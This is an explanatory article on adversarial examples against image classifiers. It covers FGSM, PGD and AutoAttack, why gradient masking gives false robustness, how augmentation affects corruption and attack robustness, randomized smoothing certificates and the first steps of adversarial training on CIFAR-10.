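# Data augmentation and gradient masking as defenses for neural networks, and why masked gradients give false security

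## Adversarial examples, gradients and the main families of defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph, and the change is too faint for a person to notice, yet a neural network that labeled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. Researchers have worked on defenses for more than a decade, and much of that work has involved data augmentation or gradient masking. Data augmentation means training the network on altered copies of its training data. Most attacks use a signal called the gradient to work out which pixels to change, and gradient masking means that the attacker finds no useful gradient to follow. Augmentation, at least in its strongest form, makes harmful changes rarer, while masking mostly makes them harder to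 find, and attackers have generally found them anyway.

Attacks on classifiers are older than the current generation of neural networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, date the first publication to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. The term "adversarial example" came about ten years later, from work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues showing that surprisingly small changes could mislead deep networks. Most research since then has dealt with images, partly because they make the effect easy to show. The evidence on defenses therefore mostly concerns image classifiers, and it applies to other models only where someone has tested that it holds.

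### Classifier, loss and gradient

An image classifier is a function. Its input x is a list of pixel values, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and its output also depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. The function computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The prediction is the class with the largest probability. With two classes, the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) can instead convert a single score z into the probability of one of them.

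A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The standard choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

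An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to each pixel. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. It has one entry per pixel, positive where brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative where darkening it would. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used for training, computes all the entries in one forward and one backward pass through the network. The gradient is a local slope, so it describes the effect of an extremely small change to this exact image and does not show whether the model's decision flips a short distance away.

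### Budgets, access and transfer

A definition of adversarial examples has to limit how much the attacker can change the input, because an attacker with no limit could simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, defines a changed input as adversarial when the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original is at most some small number ε, called the perturbation budget. The distance is most often measured with the ∞-norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Under a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital photograph. Other norms count the altered pixels (the 0-norm) or measure the straight-line distance between the two images (the 2-norm).

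Real attackers do not have to stay within such a budget, and Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited. They still defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails against attacks within the budget will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularizing the measure. Ideally, evaluators would test each image against the worst change the budget allows, but finding that change exactly is usually intractable, so they run an attack instead. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, which makes the measured accuracy too high. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and is sometimes far above it.

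Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights, while in a black-box attack they see only the model's outputs, or less. Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume white-box access, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

Keeping a model secret protects it only weakly, because adversarial examples transfer between models. An attacker who cannot see inside the target can train a different model, compute adversarial examples on that one, and submit them to the target. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, measured this on handwritten digits. Adversarial examples computed on a network with some training against attacks produced an error rate of 40.9% on an ordinary network, compared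 with about 1% on clean digits. Examples computed on the ordinary network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the network with that training. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) draws on earlier work that links easier transfer to the two models' loss gradients pointing in similar directions.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which takes a single step:

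x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Because the budget limits each pixel separately, an attacker gains nothing by leaving a pixel unchanged. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, shifting each one by the full budget in the direction of its sign would increase the loss the most. On real networks this is only an approximation, but it is good enough to cause misclassifications. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, Goodfellow and colleagues made the GoogLeNet classifier label a panda as a gibbon. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

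Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. The attack usually starts at a random point within that range. FGSM is the special case that takes one step of size ε from the original image. Extra steps help because the gradient changes as the image changes, and the attack recomputes it at each step.

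To test whether PGD gets stuck in poor local maxima, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture assumes that the gradients give the attack a useful direction. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, also used PGD to lower the accuracy of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two larger open-weight models that answer questions about pictures.

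PGD can also fail because of poor settings, such as a badly chosen step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. One is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls. Another runs the same search with a different loss, computed from differences between logits, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and keeps those that help. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defenses and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in 48 cases,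 by more than ten percentage points in 13 of them.

### An example with 100 pixels

A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows why these attacks succeed. It takes an image of 100 pixels, gives each pixel a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and computes a score by adding a constant to the weighted sum. A score above zero means class A, and one below zero means class B. Suppose an image scores +0.2 and none of its pixels is within 0.03 of pure black or pure white, so every pixel can move by 0.03 in either direction.

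An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.03 darkens the pixels with positive weights by 0.03 and brightens those with negative weights by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, so 100 of them lower it by 0.3. The score drops from +0.2 to −0.1, and the class flips from A to B. FGSM computes exactly this change, because the gradient of a linear score is the list of weights.

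If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change instead, the contributions of ±0.003 mostly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of √100 × 0.003 = 0.03, a tenth of the deliberate shift. The score would fall below zero only if at least 84 of the 100 pixels moved against the sign of their weights, which has a probability of a little over one in a trillion.

Goodfellow and colleagues show that with n pixels and weights of average size m, the deliberate shift is ε·m·n, so it grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The random shift grows only with the square root of that number. At 10,000 pixels, the deliberate shift would be a hundred times as large as the random one, and an ordinary photograph has far more pixels than that. Consistent with this, a logistic regression (a linear model) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate under FGSM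 with ε = 0.25.

Random testing is a poor guide to robustness because deliberate changes can cause failures that random ones rarely do. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker may find it directly.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same mechanism to explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim and contradicts it. An image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends between them than along a random direction. The 100-pixel example still illustrates how tiny changes to many pixels add up, but it is doubtful as a full account of why deep networks fail.

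### Gradient masking

Suppose the model in the example now multiplies its score by 1000 and passes the result through a sigmoid, so that it outputs p = σ(1000 × score) as its probability for class A. Its decisions stay the same, because p exceeds one half exactly when the score exceeds zero.

The gradient does change. With cross-entropy loss, its entry for pixel i is −1000 · (1 − p) · wᵢ, where wᵢ is that pixel's weight. At a score of +0.2, 1 − p is about e^(−200), or 10^(−87). The smallest positive number in the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning is about 10^(−45), so the computer stores 1 − p as zero. All 100 entries of the gradient are then exactly zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image. PGD also fails because a random start inside the budget typically moves the score by about 0.02 and stays in the same flat region.

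An evaluator who ran only these two attacks would record the image as robust. But the earlier change, which shifts each pixel by 0.03 against the sign of its weight, still takes the score from +0.2 to −0.1, and the model now goes from almost certain of class A to almost certain of class B. An attacker can easily find that change by differentiating the score before it enters the sigmoid, or by training a smooth model on the same task and transferring the attack.

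Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not help find them. The term goes back to Papernot and colleagues. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that results from a defense's design. In these defenses, the gradients are missing or wrong, they are random, or they vanish or explode.

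In the same example, an image is robust if its score exceeds the largest shift an attacker can cause within the budget. That shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. Suppose training had produced weights half as large while this image still scored +0.2. The largest shift would then be 0.15, and no attack within the budget, with or without gradients, could change the class. Multiplying the score by 1000 does not give this protection, because it enlarges the image's margin and the attacker's shift by the same factor. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that masking may stop gradient-based attacks, "but that does not mean that the space of adversarial perturbations decreased".

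*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), a post on the cleverhans blog about machine-learning security, reaches the same conclusion through a thought experiment, without arithmetic. OpenAI also published the thought experiment. Suppose a classifier outputs only its most likely class, such as "airplane", instead of probabilities. A tiny change to the image doesn't change that output, so the gradient is uninformative. But the model still classifies every image as it did before, so the defense makes its mistakes harder to find without correcting any of them.

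Trained networks can end up in much the same state without an artificial factor of 1000. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues whose logits were so large that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. At a budget of 0.031, the cross-entropy version of PGD in AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 79.67%, hardly below the 81.30% on clean images. The full AutoAttack left 40.22%, close to the 43.17% that Atzmon and colleagues had reported. Dividing the logits by a constant made plain PGD far more effective without changing any of the model's decisions. The alternative loss in AutoAttack addresses the problem by dividing the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival by another gap between logits, so that any common factor cancels.

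Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found the effect in networks with no defense. They trained classifiers to tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned ballots, an easy task on which networks become extremely confident. A ResNet-20, a common type of convolutional network, produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6 even for an artificial mark designed to lie close to the border between filled and empty. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities came out as exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient vanished. The gradient did not vanish for a similar mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1.

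The resulting measurements were clearly wrong. Under an attack with cross-entropy loss, one ResNet-20 kept 100% robust accuracy at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace an empty bubble with a filled one. Another, trained on data that included ambiguous marks, scored 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, even though the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does. Mahmood and colleagues then replaced the cross-entropy loss with a plain difference of logits. The network trained with ambiguous marks fell to 0% at 4/255. The other fell to 0% at 255/255 but kept 100% at 8/255 and 92.1% at 32/255. Part of its apparent robustness was therefore real, but the masked gradient had made it impossible to tell which part.

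Engineers often store a model's numbers at low precision so that it can run on a small device. This rounding, called quantization, can also mask gradients. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out that the derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so a heavily quantized model can appear to resist simple gradient attacks even though nobody designed it to. An attacker can compute the attack on a full-precision copy and transfer it to the quantized model.

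### The families of defense

Serban and colleagues classify defenses by where they intervene, separating changes to the model itself from "guards" placed in front of it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes empirical defenses, which offer no guarantee, from provable ones. Both schemes cover much the same families of defense.

Random augmentation adds randomly altered copies of the training images, such as shifted, noisy or blurred ones. The coin-toss arithmetic suggests that noise will do little against a deliberate attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with two variants of random noise as large as the attacker's budget, and FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

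Adversarial training replaces the random alterations with the output of an attack, which the training procedure recomputes as the network changes. It is the worst-case form of data augmentation, and in the same series of experiments it brought the error rate under FGSM down to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues write its aim as a nested problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the most harmful change δ within the budget, and the outer part searches for weights that keep the average loss low despite such changes.

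Regularization adds a penalty to the training loss. *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of Jacobian regularization, which keeps small changes to the input from having large effects on the output. In the 100-pixel classifier, that would mean keeping the weights small.

Input transformation is meant to destroy the attacker's changes by altering the image before it reaches the classifier, for instance by compressing it or using fewer brightness levels. Purification is meant to go further and restore the clean image, often with a generative model, a network that produces realistic images.

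Randomization defenses randomly change the input or the network. Methods reviewed in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) include resizing and padding the image at random, and switching off randomly chosen units in the network. The attacker then cannot compute the gradient of the exact function that will classify the image.

Detection methods are meant to recognize adversarial inputs and reject them. Serban and colleagues warn that a detector may need retraining for each new kind of attack, and that a learned detector can itself have adversarial examples.

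Certified methods aim for certified robustness, which is a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget alters the prediction. A linear classifier has this guarantee when its score exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Deep networks need formal verification, which analyzes the network's computation directly, or randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Both often require too much computation for practical use, according to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*.

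Many surveys add gradient masking to this list. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) puts it first of three categories and describes a defender who "deliberately hides" gradient information. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the same three categories, and Wiyatno and colleagues define masking in their glossary as a type of defense mechanism. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still presents it as a class of defense strategies.

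Gradient masking fits badly as a family of defenses. It appeared in the ballot classifiers and the quantized models, which nobody was trying to defend, and even in deliberate defenses it is usually unintended. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference and finds that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their designers had mostly presented them as input transformation, randomization or purification. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) keeps masking as a category but acknowledges that defenses produce it "sometimes unintentionally". *Adversarial Examples* (2018) takes a cleaner approach. It gives masking no section of its own, because the techniques overlap so heavily with other families, and points out the effect wherever it occurs. On that view, masking is a property that a defense from any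 family may have, and its designers may learn of it only when someone breaks the defense.

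## Augmenting with random changes: noise, corruptions and smoothing

Most image classifiers train on randomly altered copies of their training images. This takes little extra computation, usually raises accuracy on ordinary photographs, and can make a classifier much more robust to blur, noise and bad weather. On its own, it gives almost no protection against an attacker who chooses the changes. Randomized smoothing does use random noise to defend against attackers, by taking a vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input, and its robustness can be certified.

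### How the methods alter training images

The classical augmentations imitate the ordinary variation between photographs. The training program flips some images left to right, crops or shifts them, rotates them slightly, or varies their brightness, contrast and saturation. Each image keeps its label, so the network learns that these differences do not change the label. Gaussian augmentation adds noise to every pixel value, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, about two thirds of the values move by less than 0.1.

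Newer methods produce images that look less like real photographs. Cutout blanks out a square of the image. MixUp blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportion, so a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog has the target probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights each label by the area its image covers.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted varied images that still resemble the original. Their procedure makes three altered copies of an image, each with one to three randomly chosen operations such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of brightness levels. It averages the three copies with random weights and then blends the result with the original in a random proportion. The blending matters because a long chain of operations can wreck an image. The procedure runs twice per image, and the training loss gains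 an extra term:

L(p_orig, y) + λ · JS(p_orig; p_aug1; p_aug2)

Each p is the network's list of class probabilities for one version of the image, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three lists lie from their average. It is zero when the lists are identical, so minimizing it trains the network to give the same answer for all three versions.

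### Gains on common corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the test images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. The result is ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C is its counterpart for small images. Both were designed to measure robustness to common corruptions, not to worst-case changes.

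The corruptions should appear only at test time. Networks trained on one corruption tend to learn that one and fail on others, a finding that *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) traces to early work in the field. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore left noise, blur, contrast and brightness out of AugMix.

Researchers usually report ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, they add up the model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. They then average the 15 ratios and express the result as a percentage. A model with the same error rates as AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

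AugMix was a large improvement when it appeared. Averaged over four architectures, it cut the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%. MixUp reached 23.5%, while Cutout and CutMix, at 30.2% and 30.3%, did slightly worse than ordinary training. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4. Most of the benefit came from the variety of operations applied to the images. On one CIFAR-10 network, random chains of operations alone reduced the error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Blending the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term lowered it to 11.2%.

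Current results are better, though part of the progress comes from newer networks. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured an mCE of 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50, 72.8 with AugMix and 71.7 with MixUp. TrivialAugment, a simpler method that picks operations at random, reached 70.3. AugMix helped less here than in the original experiments, which used a different training schedule. A modern training recipe with stronger augmentation lowered the ResNet-50's mCE to 66.5. ConvNeXt-base, a newer architecture, scored 53.6 with such a recipe. Yang and colleagues lowered that to 50.7 by keeping the early filters whose output changes least under corruption and replacing the rest with flipped or transposed copies of them, but accuracy on clean images fell from 84.0% to 82.9%.

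*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) tested TrivialAugment on small images in combination with computer-generated training images and style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the textures of a painting. With added noise, random erasing and longer training, accuracy rose from a baseline of 71.55% to 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, and from 48.11% to 74.9% on the harder CIFAR-100-C.

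The gains are uneven across corruptions. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% under Gaussian noise but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under altered contrast. They also found that the published ImageNet-C files are harder to classify than images with the intended corruptions alone, because saving the images as JPEGs adds faint artifacts. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, the same network scored 57% when the noise was added in memory and 10% on the published files. Large-scale pretraining has not removed the problem either. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise still visibly degraded CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, from the third of five severity levels.

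### The same networks under attack

A network that handles fog and blur well may still fail completely against PGD. *AugRmixAT* (2022) compares CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture on 19 kinds of corruption and on white-box attacks with a budget of 0.031. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Corruption error | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, FGSM | Robust accuracy, PGD (20 steps) |
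|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 22.7 | 96.1 | 56.3 | 0.8 |
| MixUp | 17.7 | 97.1 | 65.7 | 3.0 |
| CutMix | 29.0 | 96.9 | 41.4 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 8.3 | 96.5 | 53.4 | 0.2 |
| PGD adversarial training | 22.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 51.1 |

AugMix removed almost two thirds of the corruption errors but left the network with a robust accuracy of 0.2%, lower than with no augmentation. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 51.1% but barely changed the average corruption error. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so no stronger attack is needed to confirm the figures close to zero.

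An evaluator who tested only with FGSM would have ranked MixUp above adversarial training. Some augmentation papers do use only this attack. *SaliencyMix* (2020), which proposes a variant of CutMix, claims a significant improvement in adversarial robustness based on FGSM alone, with a lead of 1.96 percentage points over CutMix. The original *CutMix* (2019) makes a similar claim about ImageNet networks, but in the CIFAR-10 comparison above, CutMix lowered accuracy even under FGSM.

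Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) re-examined such claims in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* and found contradictory evidence. They noticed that earlier studies had always combined the new methods with classical augmentations such as flips and crops, and had mostly fixed the share of augmented images in advance, so nobody could tell what caused a gain. They therefore trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each method alone and in combination, varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100%, and attacked every network with 100 steps of PGD.

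Used alone, MixUp, CutMix and a version of MixUp that blends the network's internal representations made the networks clearly more vulnerable than no augmentation. Cutout made them slightly more vulnerable. Classical augmentation reduced vulnerability by a wide margin, and adding it to any of the newer methods helped too. The result for MixUp differs from the small advantage in the table, but a difference between 0.8% and 3.0% is of little practical value whichever way it goes. (CutMix can help when combined with adversarial training, as *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports.)

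The good result for flips and crops depends heavily on the budget. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues ran their main ∞-norm test at 1/255, which they chose because it was just large enough to reveal differences between the networks. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, all their CIFAR-10 networks misclassified about 99.75% or more of the attacked images, with or without classical augmentation.

### Average case and worst case

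The two kinds of robustness are different quantities. Siedel and colleagues give the usual definition of corruption robustness, which is an average over a set C of corruptions:

E over c in C of P[ f(c(x)) = y ]

Robustness to attack requires the correct answer for every change within the budget:

P[ f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Rare errors hardly affect a network's average accuracy under random noise, but an attacker needs only one error within reach, as in the 100-pixel example. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues observed the same thing in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a short random step away from an image changed the prediction in roughly 0.3% to 1% of cases, while PGD with a small 2-norm budget of 0.1 fooled the networks on about half or more of the images.

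The separation is less complete than this suggests. Ford and colleagues argue that errors in random noise and adversarial examples are two signs of one underlying fault, and they start from a case that can be solved exactly. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from an image. Gaussian noise moves the image in every direction at once, but only the component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that component is a single random number with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ in noise is the probability that this number exceeds d:

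μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% on noisy copies implies that the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is √3072 × 0.1 = 5.54 from the original, more than twenty times as far as the nearest error.

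Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula. For each image, they estimated the noise level at which a network makes 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. This suggests that adversarial examples are about as near as the errors in noise predict, and that training on noise should push them further away. Gaussian augmentation moderately improved accuracy under PGD, though less than adversarial training did.

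The formula also shows why such gains stay small. To double the distance from 0.23 to 0.47, the error rate in noise would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000. The AugMix network in the table still made 16.4% errors under Gaussian noise. If that rate held for each image, the nearest error would be about one σ away. An attacker who may change every value by 0.031 can move an image a straight-line distance of up to 1.7. A network can therefore improve greatly on a corruption benchmark while nearly every image remains within the attacker's reach.

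Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, qualify the idea of a single fault. They built an artificial visual task with known class boundaries and trained on practically unlimited data. The ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true boundary, on images that people also find difficult, whereas adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Training with Gaussian noise removed most of the adversarial errors, and the rest tended to lie near the true boundary. This is encouraging for training with noise, but the result may not carry over to natural photographs, where the class boundaries are unknown and data is limited.

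The link also makes accuracy in noise a useful check on a defense. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses whose apparent robustness had come from vanishing gradients, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A quick noise test would have given reason to doubt these defenses before anyone designed a new attack. The test is not conclusive, because a handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially resists small attacks without doing better in noise.

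### Randomized smoothing

If accuracy in noise limits how close errors can be, we should be able to turn that accuracy into a guarantee. Randomized smoothing does this by replacing the classifier f with a classifier g that returns the class f predicts most often when random noise is added to the input. Earlier work had proved guarantees for such classifiers, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest one possible without further assumptions about f.

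The procedure begins with Gaussian augmentation. A network that has seen only clean images often misreads noisy ones, so the designer trains f on images with noise of standard deviation σ. To classify a new image, the program makes many copies, adds fresh noise of the same strength to each, and records the label that f gives to every copy. The output of g is the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that f chooses this label for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every changed image whose 2-norm distance from the original is less than

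R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel value by about 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or a hundred values by 16 steps each, and g would still return class A.

The proof bounds how many votes class A can lose when an attacker changes the image. Shifting the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d without changing its shape, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues show that A loses the most votes when f divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, the same geometry as in the calculation by Ford and colleagues. For that f, A's share of the votes after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, it drops from 90% to about 74% at d = 0.32 and reaches 50% at d = 0.64.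 Any other classifier with the same initial vote keeps at least as many votes for A, so A wins everywhere inside the radius.

This argument doesn't depend on any particular attack or on gradients. It covers every change shorter than R, including changes that nobody yet knows how to find. Multiplying the scores of f by 1000 would leave FGSM without usable gradients, but it would not change any votes, so the certificate would stay the same. This separates smoothing from defenses that add randomness only to make gradients unreliable. However, the guarantee applies to g, and f may still have adversarial examples very close to the image when used without the vote.

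Certifying an image takes a lot of computation, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network and the program has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A, then set p_B to one minus that bound. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, with up to a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

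Predicting without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also try to force an abstention by finding a change within the radius that brings the vote near a tie.

Stronger protection requires more noise, which destroys detail and lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of clean images, and 49% were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, it was right on 57%, and 37% were certified at a radius of 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it was right on 44%, and 12% were certified at a radius of 3.0. An ordinary ResNet-50, the same type of network, is right on about 76% of clean images.

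The certificate also fits the 2-norm much better than the per-pixel budgets used in most attacks. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over the about 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 color photograph, is less than half a brightness step per value. Certifying against every change of 8/255 per value would require a radius of about 12, far beyond those that Cohen and colleagues reached. Later work summarized in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) enlarged the certified radii by training f on adversarial examples as well as noise, and used other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes. The overview also lists several negative results on what smoothing can achieve.

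## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and what augmentation adds to it

Randomized smoothing certifies little at per-pixel budgets such as 8/255. Adversarial training has the best record at these budgets. It offers no guarantee, but it has held up against stronger attacks than its designers used. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen from about 44% for the first well-tested adversarially trained network to about 74%. Extra training images, most of them computer-generated, account for a large part of that rise. For several years, augmentation beyond random crops and flips seemed to add nothing, until researchers changed how they produced the final network from a training run.

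### The min-max objective and one training step

The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, given earlier, is to find weights that keep the average loss low on the worst permitted version of each image. If the loss were small for every permitted change to every image, no attack within the budget could succeed. In practice, PGD supplies the worst version. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, one training step goes as follows:

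1. The program draws a batch of training images and randomly crops and flips them.
2. It moves each image to a random starting point within the budget.
3. It runs seven steps of PGD against the network's current weights, each changing the pixels by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It computes the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
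5. It moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

When the same photograph comes up again, the network has changed, and the attack starts afresh from a new random point.

Changing the weights in step 5 also changes which attack is worst, so the step may not make progress on the min-max problem. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth, the gradient at the worst-case input also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, since their units have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

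Steps 1 and 3 both alter an image and keep its label, which is why adversarial training counts as data augmentation. A random crop does not depend on the network, whereas PGD looks for the alteration that the current network handles worst. In the 100-pixel classifier example, the clean image scores +0.2, and the worst change within a budget of 0.03 lowers the score to −0.1. With a sigmoid output, the loss is 0.60 on the clean image and 0.74 on the attacked one. Halving the weights while keeping the clean score at +0.2 reduces the worst-case loss to 0.67. Ordinary training gains nothing from this change because the clean loss stays at 0.60.

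Multiplying the score by 1000, which masked the gradient in the earlier example, would raise the worst-case loss to 100. In principle, the min-max objective therefore penalizes masking heavily, but in practice it does so only if the attack in step 3 finds the harmful change. If the gradient were exactly zero, PGD would return a harmless image and the program would record a loss near zero. Training with a weak attack, such as a single-step one, can therefore produce a network that masks its gradients.

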